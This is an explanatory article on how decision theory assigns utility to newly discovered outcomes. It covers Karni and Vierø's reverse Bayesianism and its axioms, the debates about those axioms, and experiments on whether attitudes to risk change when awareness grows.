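# Assigning utility to newly discovered outcomes in decision theory under unawareness

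## What is an undiscovered outcome, and why does expected utility theory have no value for it?

Decision theory studies how an agent, usually a person, ought to choose when she cannot be sure what her choice will lead to. Most of the field uses expected utility theory, in which she has a probability for each way the world might be and a utility, a number for how much she wants it, for each outcome. Under this theory, she should take the option with the highest average utility, weighted by the probabilities.

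All of this assumes that the agent knows what the possible outcomes are, and sometimes she does not. The economists Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, give the discoveries of HIV and of the structure of DNA as examples. Nobody could have listed either beforehand as something that might happen, if only because nobody had the words. An undiscovered outcome is a real possibility that the agent has not thought of at all. Decision theorists call her condition unawareness, and they call it awareness growth when she becomes aware of a new possibility.

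### Acts, states and outcomes

Karni and Vierø also give an example in which a patient with high cholesterol has to choose between two medicines. The old one, a1, has been in use for some time. The new one, a2, has just come onto the market but did better in tests. Each medicine either brings her cholesterol below the target (success) or does not (failure). Each might also have a long-term side effect that nobody has yet conceived of, but for now the patient is not considering that possibility.

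Taking a1 and taking a2 are her acts. Success and failure are the outcomes; economists usually say "consequences". What she is uncertain about is the state of the world, and a state is a full answer to the question which outcome each available act would produce. With two medicines and two outcomes there are four states:

| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 (old medicine) | success | failure | success | failure |
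| a2 (new medicine) | success | success | failure | failure |

Both medicines work in s1, only the new one works in s2, only the old one works in s3, and neither works in s4. The patient will take just one of them and may never find out which column she was in, but the theory only requires each column to specify what would result from either choice.

Let success be worth 1 and failure 0, and suppose she gives the four states probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over all the states, of the probability of the state times the utility of what the act yields there:

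EU(a) = P(s1)·u(a(s1)) + P(s2)·u(a(s2)) + P(s3)·u(a(s3)) + P(s4)·u(a(s4))

The old medicine succeeds in s1 and s3, which gives 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The new one succeeds in s1 and s2, which gives 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, so she should take the new one.

### Preferences first, numbers second

In modern expected utility theory, the theorist starts with the patient's preferences and derives her utilities from them. A representation theorem justifies this by showing that if someone's ranking of options obeys certain axioms, then there are numbers such that she ranks the options exactly as if she were comparing expected utilities.

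John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known theorem of this kind in the 1940s. Their options are lotteries, which yield outcomes with known probabilities, and they assume four axioms. First, the agent can compare any two lotteries. Second, her comparisons do not run in circles. Third, if she ranks one lottery between two others, she is indifferent between it and some gamble on those two. Fourth, a component that two lotteries share does not affect how she ranks them. A decade later Leonard Savage did without the known probabilities. His options are acts, which are functions from states to outcomes, and he derived both the agent's probabilities and her utilities from a rich enough ranking of acts. That ranking must cover every way of assigning outcomes to states. In the patient's case there are sixteen such acts, most of which the patient could not actually choose.

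Expected utility theory also uses lotteries to measure utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example with three holidays, in which someone likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. To measure how much she values Bangkok relative to the other two, we offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and vary the odds until she no longer cares whether she gets the lottery or a sure trip to Bangkok. If she reaches that point when Cardiff has a chance of 3/4, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

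But the choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If we multiply each utility by 4 and add 1, Amsterdam gets 1, Bangkok 4 and Cardiff 5, and these numbers represent the same preferences. In general, if u represents someone's preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and given the axioms, no other function does. Decision theorists call this uniqueness up to positive linear transformation. The zero point and the size of the unit are conventions, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the relative distances between outcomes are facts about the agent.

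When success and failure are the only possible outcomes of the two medicines, the numbers 1 and 0 represent only her preference for success. Any two numbers would do if the larger went to success. Once those two are chosen, the number for a third outcome can't be chosen freely. It can come only from her comparisons between that outcome and the other two, and she can't make those comparisons about something she has never thought of.

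Expected utility theory has no value for an undiscovered outcome because the utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assigns real numbers only to outcomes in a given set. An undiscovered outcome is not in that set, so its utility is undefined rather than low, average or zero.

Zero is not a harmless default for such cases, because it has no fixed meaning. On the patient's scale, an outcome worth 0 is exactly as bad as failure. On the equivalent scale where success is 5 and failure is 1, an outcome worth 0 is worse than failure and corresponds to −0.25 on the first scale. Counting unknown outcomes as zero therefore leads to different choices depending on the scale, even though the choice between equivalent scales should not matter.

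Standard theory works because it takes the list of outcomes as given. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson describe the history of decision theory as leaving more and more to the agent's own perspective. Von Neumann and Morgenstern left only desires to the agent, and Savage added probabilities. The states and outcomes were still treated as an objective part of the problem, and Steele and Stefánsson regard letting these vary with the agent's awareness as the natural next step. In *Language-based Decisions*, Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021) also question where the states and outcomes come from, and propose constructing them from descriptions of actions in a simple language.

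### Unawareness is not probability zero

A person who assigns an outcome probability zero has considered it and can say how she would feel about it. Expected utility theory therefore can't use probability zero to represent outcomes she has never considered.

Suppose the patient is certain that the new medicine cannot fail. Then s3 and s4 have probability zero for her. Savage calls such states null and identifies them from preferences: a state is null if she doesn't care what any act would yield in it. Failure keeps its utility of 0. It is still an outcome of the old medicine, and even if she were certain that neither medicine could fail, she could rank failure against success if asked. If she later changes her mind about the new medicine, she will need new probabilities but can keep her utilities.

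Karni and Vierø's *Reverse Bayesianism*, a 2010 working paper published in the *American Economic Review* in 2013, distinguishes discovering a link between known things from discovering a new outcome. One of its examples of a missing link is yellow fever in Panama. During the French attempt to dig the canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, and the mosquitoes that carried the disease bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about yellow fever and about the bowls, but not that the two were connected. Karni and Vierø count syphilis, by contrast, as a new outcome for Europeans after Columbus, so discovering it enlarged the set of things that could happen.

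The treatment of the missing link is a little strained as history, because it assumes the French doctors conceived of the link and rejected it as impossible, when presumably it never occurred to them. This classification causes no problem for utility, though, because everyone in Panama already had an attitude to catching yellow fever, whatever they believed about its causes.

The usual Bayesian rule of learning, on which an agent adopts her old probabilities conditional on what she has learnt, cannot handle either kind of discovery. It can eliminate possibilities, but it cannot raise a probability from zero or add a new state. An agent who discovers a new link therefore needs some other way to set her probabilities, and one who discovers a new outcome also needs a utility for it.

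The contrast is less clear in Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, the main rival to Savage's among philosophers. Jeffrey ranks propositions instead of acts and leaves out any proposition with probability zero, so impossible propositions have no utility in his theory either. But the agent still has an opinion about an impossible proposition, because she assigns it probability zero, while she has no opinion about a proposition she has never conceived of.

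Steele and Stefánsson define unawareness broadly. On their definition, an agent is aware of a possibility if she could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Their main historical case is the greenhouse effect. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, some people saw imported coal as a workable alternative, and the effect of burning coal on the climate played no part in the decision. Scientists had raised the possibility of such an effect in the nineteenth century, but it did not become widely known until the 1970s. An outcome can therefore be undiscovered for the person choosing even if someone else has already described it in a journal. The definition also covers simple oversight, as when a conservationist releases a moth to eat an invasive cactus and doesn't stop to think that the moth might eat native plants.

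Assigning utility is harder at one end of this range than at the other. The conservationist already cares about pests, and once someone mentions the native plants, she will know at once how bad losing them would be. But a person hearing for the first time of a disease unlike any she knows may have to work out what she thinks of it.

### What a new outcome does to the states

Savage took the states as given, but Karni and Vierø construct them using a method that other economists introduced in the 1980s. The table of medicines above is an example. The method starts with the acts the agent can perform and the outcomes she knows of. Each way of assigning one of those outcomes to every act is a state. With m outcomes and n acts, there are mⁿ states, so two outcomes and two acts give 2² = 4 states.

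(There is an air of circularity here, since acts were functions from states to outcomes and states are now functions from acts to outcomes. It's harmless. The two medicines come first, as plain courses of action, and the states come out of them. After that one can read either medicine as a row of the table, and make up further acts as bets on the columns.)

The construction matters because it ties the states to the list of outcomes. Suppose the side effect comes to light, and call it c3. There are now 3² = 9 states. The old four survive unchanged, and five more join them:

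| | s5 | s6 | s7 | s8 | s9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 (old medicine) | c3 | c3 | success | failure | c3 |
| a2 (new medicine) | success | failure | c3 | c3 | c3 |

A new act, such as a third medicine, would instead have split each of the original four states in two, according to whether that medicine works. The table would then have 2³ = 8 states and the same outcomes as before.

Treating c3 as a separate outcome is a choice about how to describe outcomes. An outcome has to include everything the patient cares about in what happens to her, so "success" in the first table must mean lower cholesterol and no side effect. If it had meant only lower cholesterol, the discovery would have split success into a better and a worse version, and the value she had put on it would be open to question.

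Suppose she now redoes the choice. The old medicine's long record convinces her that it does not cause the side effect, so she gives s5, s6 and s9 probability zero. She gives s7 and s8 a probability of 0.05 each and lowers the original four states, s1 to s4, to 0.36, 0.27, 0.18 and 0.09. These figures are only illustrative, and how she ought to arrive at them is a separate question. The old medicine succeeds in s1, s3 and s7, so its expected utility is 0.59. The new one's is 0.63 + 0.10·u(c3), which she cannot calculate until u(c3) has a value.

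The new medicine remains the better choice if u(c3) is above −0.4, and otherwise she should go back to the old one. A utility of −0.4 means that she would be indifferent between certain failure and a gamble with two chances in seven of success and five in seven of the side effect. Nobody could have asked her to consider that gamble before the side effect was discovered.

This raises two questions. The first is what utility c3 has once she has discovered it, and whether her earlier preferences constrain the answer. The second arises earlier, while she still has only the first table. She may well suspect that a medicine that has just finished its trials will have an effect she has not foreseen, and she has to decide how much that suspicion should count against a2 when she cannot describe the effect. People who design artificial agents ask the same questions, because an agent that learns may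 replace the model of the world in which its designers defined its goal and then encounter states to which the goal assigns no value.

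## How do Karni and Vierø carry preferences over to a larger set of outcomes?

The patient ranked her options before the side effect was discovered, and now she needs a new ranking. Expected utility theory doesn't require the new ranking to resemble the old one. In 1966 the economist Kelvin Lancaster complained about a similar gap in consumer theory. When a new good comes on the market, he wrote, economists have to replace the old utility function with a completely new one, and even a full map of someone's preferences among the old goods gives them no information about the new function. He called a theory that can't use such information "a remarkably empty one". Karni and Vierø (2013) quote this passage in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism* and point out that their own theory provides some of the missing information.

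Karni and Vierø add axioms that link a person's preferences before her awareness grows (her prior preferences) to her preferences afterwards (her posterior preferences). An extension rule relates utilities on a larger set of outcomes to utilities on a smaller one. Theirs is about as simple as such a rule could be, because the old outcomes keep their old utilities.

### One ranking for each level of awareness

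The model uses Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann's 1963 framework, which puts von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries inside Savage's acts. In this framework, an act assigns a lottery over the known outcomes to each state. While the patient knows only of success and failure, one act gives her an even chance of success in s1 and s2 and certain failure in s3 and s4. No doctor could prescribe this act, but she only has to be able to imagine it as a bet on how the two medicines would turn out. Karni and Vierø call it a conceivable act. A constant act yields the same lottery in every state, so when she ranks constant acts she is ranking lotteries.

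After the discovery there are nine states, and lotteries can include the side effect c3, so the patient has a new set of conceivable acts to rank. An old act doesn't belong to this set because it assigns nothing to states s5 to s9. But a lottery over success and failure is also a lottery over all three outcomes, with zero probability on the side effect, so she can rank it both before and after the discovery.

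Because the sets of acts differ, she has a separate preference relation for each level of awareness. Let ≽ stand for her prior preferences and ≽* for her posterior ones, so p ≽ q means she considered p at least as good as q before the discovery. At each level she treats her current list of outcomes as complete. Karni and Vierø later described her as myopic for this reason, and in their 2017 model she can expect further discoveries.

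Five axioms apply within each level. Three carry von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions over from lotteries to acts. These include continuity and independence. Continuity excludes acts so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of them would outweigh everything else. Independence requires that a component two acts share does not affect how the decision maker ranks them. The fourth axiom, monotonicity, requires that if she prefers lottery p to lottery q, she also prefers getting p to getting q in any group of states she considers possible, whatever the act yields in other states. The value of success therefore doesn't depend on the state in which it occurs. The last axiom, nontriviality, requires that she is not indifferent among all acts.

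Anscombe and Aumann proved that someone who obeys these axioms ranks acts by expected utility. Her utility function is unique up to positive linear transformation, and only one set of probabilities fits her preferences. So the patient has a utility function u and probabilities π before the discovery, and a utility function u* and probabilities π* after it.

So far, nothing connects u and u*, because all five axioms compare acts only with other acts at the same level of awareness. The patient could prefer success to failure on Monday, hear about the side effect overnight, and prefer failure to success on Tuesday without violating any of them.

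### Why the old outcomes keep their utilities

Karni and Vierø exclude this kind of reversal with an axiom they call invariant risk preferences. For all lotteries p and q over outcomes that she knows of at both levels,

p ≽ q if and only if p ≽* q.

In Karni and Vierø's model, a decision maker who discovers a new outcome still ranks lotteries over the old outcomes as she did before.

This axiom requires little of the patient, because her old lotteries differ only in the chance of success and she just has to keep preferring a higher chance. It requires more when there are three or more old outcomes. The traveller who liked Cardiff best and Amsterdam least was indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Suppose she now hears of a city she didn't know existed. She must keep the three old cities in the same order and still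 be indifferent at exactly 3/4. If she would now give up Bangkok for a 1/2 chance of Cardiff and a 1/2 chance of Amsterdam, she violates the axiom.

The proof that utilities carry over is short. Before the discovery, u represents her ranking of the old lotteries. After it, u* represents her ranking of all lotteries, old ones included. By invariant risk preferences she ranks the old lotteries as she did before, so u and u* represent the same ranking of the same lotteries. Two utility functions can do this only if one is a positive linear transformation of the other. There are therefore numbers a and b, with b positive, such that for every old outcome c

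u*(c) = b·u(c) + a.

Since the zero and the unit of u* are conventions, we can choose them so that u*(c) = u(c), which makes u* an extension of u.

For example, suppose the traveller's measured posterior utilities are 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok, 5 for Cardiff and 3 for the new city. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 gives 0, 0.75 and 1 for the old cities, as before, and 0.5 for the new one. The axiom guarantees the three old values, but nothing in the model restricts the 0.5, which comes entirely from her posterior preferences.

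The axiom also allows her to find the new city so much better than the old ones that they all now seem dull. On a scale where the new city is 1 and Amsterdam is 0, Bangkok might be 0.075 and Cardiff 0.1. These are the old utilities divided by ten, so she ranks the old lotteries as she did before. She violates the axiom only if the discovery changes that ranking.

### Why the old states keep their probability ratios

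Karni and Vierø use a further axiom, awareness consistency, to link the probabilities. Take two old acts, f and g. Extend them to acts f′ and g′ on the larger table, so that f′ yields what f yields in every old state she considered possible, and g′ yields what g yields there. Everywhere else f′ and g′ yield the same as each other. The axiom requires that

f ≽ g if and only if f′ ≽* g′.

The idea resembles Savage's "sure-thing principle", on which a comparison of two acts should not depend on states where they yield the same thing. The patient gave her first four states probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Let f give her a 2/3 chance of success in s2 and failure in the other states, and let g give her certain success in s3 and failure in the others. She is indifferent between them, because 0.3 × 2/3 and 0.2 × 1 both come to 0.2. After the discovery she faces the extended acts, which here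 both yield the side effect in all five new states:

| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 to s9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f′ | failure | 2/3 chance of success, otherwise failure | failure | failure | c3 |
| g′ | failure | failure | success | failure | c3 |

Awareness consistency requires her to remain indifferent. She does so if her revised probabilities for the old states are 0.36, 0.27, 0.18 and 0.09, because 0.27 × 2/3 and 0.18 × 1 both equal 0.18. If she had instead assigned 0.20 to s3 and 0.27 to s2, she would now prefer g′, which would violate the axiom.

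The general proof works the same way. In the expected utilities of f′ and g′, the terms for the new states are identical and cancel. Her posterior preference between f′ and g′ therefore depends only on what f and g yield in the old states, weighted by her new probabilities for those states. Her prior preference between f and g depended on the same yields weighted by her old probabilities. Awareness consistency requires the two comparisons to agree for every pair of acts. Since only one set of probabilities fits a given ranking, her new probabilities for the old states must be her old ones multiplied by a common factor. For any two old states s and s′ that she considered possible,

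π(s) / π(s′) = π*(s) / π*(s′).

The patient multiplied each of her old probabilities by 0.9 and gave the remaining 0.1 to new states. A Bayesian who held these new probabilities and then learnt that one of the old states was the true one would divide the old states' probabilities by 0.9 to get 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Karni and Vierø call the patient's rule reverse Bayesianism because it does this calculation in the opposite direction.

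She can satisfy awareness consistency without having settled how bad the side effect is, because whatever utility c3 has, it contributes the same amount to f′ and g′.

Their theorem combines the two results. If someone obeys the five axioms at each level, along with invariant risk preferences and awareness consistency, then she maximises expected utility at each level, the old outcomes keep their utilities, and the old states keep their probability ratios. Conversely, anyone whose preferences fit this description obeys all the axioms.

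The theorem doesn't determine how much probability should move to the new states. The patient moved a tenth of the total, but she could have moved half without violating the theorem. Karni and Vierø deny that this is a serious limitation. They point out that Savage's theory doesn't prescribe an agent's initial probabilities either, but derives them from her preferences. The probabilities of the new states can come from her posterior preferences in the same way.

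They also prove two theorems for discoveries that add no outcomes. If the patient hears of a third medicine, each old state splits in two, and the total probabilities of the pairs stand in the same ratios as the probabilities of the old states. If she was certain that the new medicine could not fail and then learns that it can, s3 and s4 gain positive probabilities while s1 and s2 keep their ratio. Both theorems assume invariant risk preferences. In these cases the assumption settles all her utilities, because she had already compared every outcome on the list.

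### Why should a discovery leave risk preferences alone?

In a draft from March 2012, Karni and Vierø called their linking axiom "act independence" and based it on the idea that people's preferences over the satisfaction of basic needs don't change. For example, a traveller who learns of a new city still needs food and sleep, and presumably cares about them as much as she did before. By September of that year, they had renamed the axiom "invariant risk preferences" and described it as the assumption that attitudes to risk do not depend on the level of awareness.

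Basic needs give the axiom only partial support. They make it plausible that someone who preferred a meal to hunger will still prefer it after a discovery. But the axiom also requires that she still demand the same odds to give up a plain meal for a gamble between a feast and hunger. Two people with the same needs can differ over such gambles, and one person's attitude to them might change over time.

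(The old name can mislead. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, in *Reverse Bayesianism and act independence*, use "act independence" for an assumption about belief revision, which has nothing to do with utility. It is meant to narrow down the probabilities that reverse Bayesianism leaves open. In a 2020 draft of that paper, *Operationalizing Reverse Bayesianism*, they show that someone who accepts the assumption needs only the probabilities of the new events to work out all the rest.)

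Dominiak and Tserenjigmid (2018) gave the axiom a different sort of support in *Belief consistency and invariant risk preferences*. They proved that it is redundant, because awareness consistency and the expected utility axioms already imply it. Let p and q be lotteries over old outcomes, and let f yield p in every old state and g yield q in every old state. Let f′ and g′ extend f and g to the new states, where they yield the same as each other. By awareness consistency, the decision maker prefers f′ to g′ after the discovery exactly when she preferred p to q before it. Since f′ and g′ differ only in that one yields p in the old states and the other yields q, monotonicity implies that she prefers f′ to g′ exactly when she now prefers p to q. Her ranking of p and q must therefore be the same before and after the discovery.

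One could take this as support for the invariant risk preferences axiom, since anyone who accepts awareness consistency and the expected utility axioms must accept it too. It also makes the theory harder to defend. If a discovery changes how someone ranks the old lotteries, she must violate either awareness consistency or an expected utility axiom, and Karni and Vierø's argument for reverse Bayesianism no longer applies to her. The invariant risk preferences axiom doesn't imply awareness consistency, so an economist who gave up awareness consistency could still assume that axiom separately, and the proof that utilities carry over would still work.

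### Doing without expected utility

In many experiments, people depart systematically from expected utility theory, and Karni and Vierø wanted to know whether their own results depended on it. *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism* (revised 2015) replaces the expected utility axioms with weaker ones by Mark Machina and David Schmeidler. The agent still assigns a probability to each state and uses these probabilities to turn each act into a lottery over outcomes. But she need not rank the lotteries by their expected utility. She may pay extra for certainty in a way that the independence axiom forbids.

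Karni and Vierø keep invariant risk preferences in this setting but weaken awareness consistency. The weaker version covers only comparisons between a bet on a single old state and a lottery with known odds, where the only prizes are the best and worst old outcomes. Before the discovery, the patient was indifferent between a lottery with a 30% chance of success and a bet that yields success in s2 and failure otherwise. The extended bet yields the same 30% lottery in the new states. With her revised probabilities, it gives her a total chance of success of 0.27 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.30, so she is still indifferent. Karni and Vierø show that comparisons like this are enough to preserve the probability ratios.

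They are not enough to preserve her attitude to anything between the best and worst outcomes. The weakened axiom would involve only Cardiff and Amsterdam, so the traveller could satisfy it while completely changing her opinion of Bangkok. Dominiak and Tserenjigmid's shortcut therefore can't be used here, and invariant risk preferences has to be assumed separately. With that assumption, her whole ranking of the old lotteries carries over, even if it isn't based on utilities for single outcomes.

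### When a discovery rules out old states

The 2013 theorem for new outcomes assumes that every state the agent considered possible before the discovery remains possible after it. Scientific discoveries often violate this assumption. The Michelson–Morley experiment compared the speed of light in perpendicular directions to detect motion through the aether, a substance that physicists thought filled empty space. It found no difference, so physicists had to accept an unexpected result and also give up possibilities they had taken seriously.

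In *Reverse Bayesianism: A Generalization* (2020), Karni and Vierø, now writing with Quitzé Valenzuela-Stookey, extend the theorem to such cases. Their example is an injured athlete who is deciding whether to take a painkiller. He is sure that without the drug he will be ready to compete next year but not next month. With the drug, he thinks there is an even chance that he will be ready next month. Then he discovers that the drug is highly addictive. If he takes it he will need rehabilitation, which rules out next month, and he may never compete again, an outcome he had not considered. Three states matter:

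| | s2 | s4 | s8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| take the drug | next month | next year | never |
| abstain | next year | next year | next year |
| probability before | 0.5 | 0.5 | not yet conceived of |
| probability after | 0 | positive | positive |

Taking the drug could only help him before the discovery, but now it can only hurt him. If competing next month has utility 1 and competing next year has utility 0, the drug's expected utility was 0.5 and is now negative, provided that he would rather compete next year than never.

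The original form of awareness consistency doesn't allow this change of mind, so the 2020 paper restricts it to pairs of old acts that yield the same outcome in every state the discovery rules out. Taking the drug and abstaining yield different outcomes in s2, which is one of those states, so the athlete may reverse his preference between them. The theorem preserves probability ratios only among states that he considered possible both before and after the discovery. Only s4 meets that condition, so there is no ratio to preserve. His preference for competing next month rather than next year does carry over, although he no longer believes that the drug can make competing next month possible.

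He could arrive at the same beliefs in two steps, first adding the new state and then ruling out s2 by ordinary Bayesian learning. The difference matters if he has to decide whether to take the drug after the first step but before the second. At that point he has heard that the drug might end his career but still thinks it might have him ready next month, and he could reasonably take it.

Following Dominiak and Tserenjigmid's result, the 2020 paper drops invariant risk preferences as a separate axiom. This works as long as at least one old state survives the discovery. If none did, the restricted form of awareness consistency would apply only to pairs of acts that are identical in every state that matters, so it would not connect prior and posterior preferences. One would again have to assume that the old utilities carry over.

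### An objection about beliefs

Philosophers have mostly argued about the probabilities. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson accept that reverse Bayesianism is compelling in the special settings its defenders use, but offer counterexamples to it as a general requirement of rationality. In a variation on one of their examples, someone knows that tonight's film will be French or German, and a thriller or a comedy, then realises that it could be a drama. If she also believes that most dramas at this cinema are French, she should now think a French film more likely relative to a German one, contrary to reverse Bayesianism. The example doesn't contradict Karni and Vierø's theorem, because the theorem's old states cover only thrillers and comedies. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that awareness growth can change how an agent understands her old propositions, leaving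 her no clear way to separate the beliefs it affects from those it doesn't.

### Do people's attitudes to risk stay the same?

Karni and Vierø present their theory partly as a way to predict what people will do when something unforeseen happens. Experiments can therefore test its assumption of invariant risk preferences, whether or not that assumption is a good standard of rationality.

A person would violate this condition if a discovery made her more averse to risk. Suppose she is at first indifferent between €4 for certain and an even chance of €10 or nothing. On a scale where nothing is 0 and €10 is 1, €4 has a utility of 0.5 for her. If after the discovery she is indifferent between €3 for certain and the same gamble, then €3 has a utility of 0.5 and €4 has a higher one. No change of scale will turn her old utilities into her new ones.

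Ma and Schipper (2017), in *Does Exposure to Unawareness Affect Risk Preferences?*, looked for changes of this kind. Their participants chose repeatedly between a lottery and a sure outcome, and the experimenters varied the sure outcome. The experiment had three phases, of which the first and the third were identical for everyone. In the second phase, participants faced one of five kinds of lottery:

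- an ordinary lottery, as a control;
- a lottery with some outcomes that participants knew they were unaware of, though they knew how many outcomes there were;
- a similar lottery for which they did not know the number either;
- a lottery with outcomes that they did not know they were missing;
- an ambiguous lottery, which is one with unclear probabilities.

If exposure to unawareness changes attitudes to risk, the groups should differ in the third phase, even though everyone faces the same choices again. Ma and Schipper could not reject the hypothesis that risk preferences stay the same. They subtitled the paper "A Preliminary Result", and failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing that there is none.

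*Past Experience of Uncertainty Affects Risk Aversion* (Mengel, Tsakas and Vostroknutov, 2016) did find an effect. The experimenters exposed participants to environments with different degrees of uncertainty, then studied their choices in periods 17 to 32. Participants who had known very little about the possible states in their earlier environment chose high-variance lotteries less often than the others, and low-variance lotteries more often. The experimenters also estimated each person's risk attitude and found that the treatments could be ranked by first-order stochastic dominance, which means that the groups differed in a consistent direction across the whole range of risk attitudes, not just on average.

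Differences in design might explain the conflicting results. In their first phase, Ma and Schipper measured each participant's attitude to risk before the exposure, so they can separate a change in someone's attitude from a difference that already existed. Their participants also chose between a lottery and a sure thing, whereas the effect that Mengel and her colleagues report concerns choices between more and less variable lotteries. Someone might become wary of high variance without showing it much when one option is safe.

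Whether this effect counts against Karni and Vierø depends on what caused it. After sixteen rounds in a confusing environment, a person may become cautious because the experience was unpleasant, whether or not she discovered any new outcomes. That would tell us little about awareness growth. But if the discoveries themselves made participants more cautious, invariant risk preferences is false of those participants. Dominiak and Tserenjigmid's result implies that they must also violate awareness consistency or expected utility theory, so the finding would also count against the 2013 account of their beliefs.

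More recent work has tested both parts of the theory. *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (Schipper, 2025) cites Araujo and Piermont (2023) for a further test of whether risk preferences change with awareness, and Becker and colleagues (2022) for the first experimental study of reverse Bayesianism.

Schipper acknowledges that participants in his experiment with Ma became aware only of additional lottery outcomes, not of anything like what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls a transformative experience, which can change what a person cares about. An extra prize gives people little reason to reconsider how much they value the old ones. But a patient who learns that a medicine could change her personality might well reconsider how much she cares about her cholesterol compared with everything else, and the lottery experiment does not show whether her old utilities would carry over.

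## What determines the utility of the new outcome itself?

Karni and Vierø's model did not restrict the utility that the traveller could give the new city. She arrived at 0.5 by comparing the city, after she heard of it, with lotteries over the old ones.

### Measuring a new outcome against old ones

Suppose the patient now knows about the side effect c3, and let v be its utility. Success is still worth 1 to her and failure 0. (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø also assign 1 to the best old outcome and 0 to the worst in the proof of their 2020 theorem.) We can find v by the method that gave Bangkok a utility of 0.75, but Bangkok lay between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and we now have to allow for a new outcome that may be better or worse than everything on the old list.

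If the side effect lies between failure and success, the method works unchanged. When she is indifferent between the side effect for certain and a lottery with a chance p of success and otherwise failure,

v = p·1 + (1 − p)·0 = p.

Now suppose that the side effect is welcome, perhaps because the medicine also cures her migraines, and that she likes it better than success. No lottery over success and failure is good enough to match it. We therefore make success the sure thing and put the side effect into the lottery, with a chance q of the side effect and otherwise failure. When she is indifferent,

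1 = q·v + (1 − q)·0, so v = 1/q.

If she reaches that point when q is 25%, the side effect is worth 4.

If the side effect is worse than failure, then failure becomes the sure thing, and the lottery gives her a chance r of success and otherwise the side effect. When she is indifferent,

0 = r·1 + (1 − r)·v, so v = −r/(1 − r).

If she reaches that point when r is two-thirds, the side effect has a utility of −2. This means she would accept up to a one-in-three chance of the side effect to avoid certain failure and have a chance of success.

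One such comparison is enough, because the expected utility axioms then determine the rest. If v is −2, a lottery with a 5/6 chance of success and a 1/6 chance of the side effect has an expected utility of 5/6 − 2/6 = 0.5, so she must be indifferent between it and an even chance of success or failure. If she isn't, she has violated one of the axioms, and no single number describes her attitude to the side effect.

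If she would refuse any gamble with even the smallest chance of the side effect, no value of r would make her indifferent, and she would violate the continuity axiom. So v can be as low as we like, but it must be finite.

Very low and very high values are hard to measure, though. If she is indifferent when r is 98%, v is −49, but if r is 99%, v is −99. Changing her answer by one percentage point makes the outcome roughly twice as bad, and few people could say with confidence which of the two chances would leave them indifferent.

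### Why the old preferences leave the number open

An economist who knew all of the patient's prior preferences still could not work out v. This follows from Karni and Vierø's 2013 theorem for new outcomes. The theorem is an equivalence, so any preferences of the form described earlier satisfy the axioms.

We can use this to build posterior preferences for her from any prior utilities and probabilities. We keep the utilities of the old outcomes and assign the side effect any number v. We then scale down the probabilities of the old states by a common factor and spread the remainder over the new states. She ranks acts on the larger table by expected utility, using these numbers. The resulting preferences have the required form, so by the theorem they satisfy every axiom, including those that link them to her prior preferences.

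Since we could have picked any v, her prior preferences and the axioms together do not determine it. Karni and Vierø don't state this result, but we can infer it from their theorem using only the steps just given.

The two linking axioms don't determine the side effect's utility, v, because they cover only comparisons in which the side effect doesn't matter, either because neither option can lead to it or because both yield it in the same states. The number v affects only the remaining comparisons, and no axiom connects those to preferences held before the discovery. Two patients could agree about every act before the discovery, then one could value the side effect at 0.9 and the other at −50, and both would satisfy the axioms.

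### A choice that depends on the missing number

This freedom matters because the medicine a patient should take can depend on v. Another patient, for example, chooses between the same two medicines but has different probabilities. The table shows the four old states and the two new ones that she thinks possible after the discovery, with her probabilities before and after.

| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s7 | s8 |
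|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 (old medicine) | success | failure | success | failure | success | failure |
| a2 (new medicine) | success | success | failure | failure | c3 | c3 |
| probability before | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.1 | not yet conceived of | not yet conceived of |
| probability after | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Before the discovery, the old medicine's expected utility is 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65 and the new one's is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, so she prefers the new one. She then learns that the new medicine can cause the side effect and assigns this a probability of 0.2. She assigns 0.15 of that to the state where the old medicine would have succeeded and 0.05 to the state where it would have failed. She multiplies the old states' probabilities by 0.8, which preserves their ratios.

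The old medicine is now worth 0.4 + 0.12 + 0.15 = 0.67, and the new one is worth 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2v = 0.6 + 0.2v. She should stay with the new medicine if v is above 0.35 and switch to the old one if it is below. If she values the side effect at 0.5, the new medicine is worth 0.70, so she should stay with it. If she values the side effect at 0.2, the new medicine is worth 0.64, so she should switch. Both values are consistent with all her earlier preferences.

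Knowing where the side effect comes in her ranking of outcomes may not help an observer predict her choice. Suppose he knows that she considers it worse than success but better than failure. Then v is between 0 and 1, but it could be above or below 0.35, so he still can't tell which medicine she will choose. Chambers and Hayashi (2018), in *Reverse Bayesianism: A Comment*, showed more generally that when new outcomes appear, Karni and Vierø's model permits arbitrary reversals of preference over feasible actions (here, the two medicines), even if an outside observer can uniquely identify the decision maker's ranking of the outcomes.

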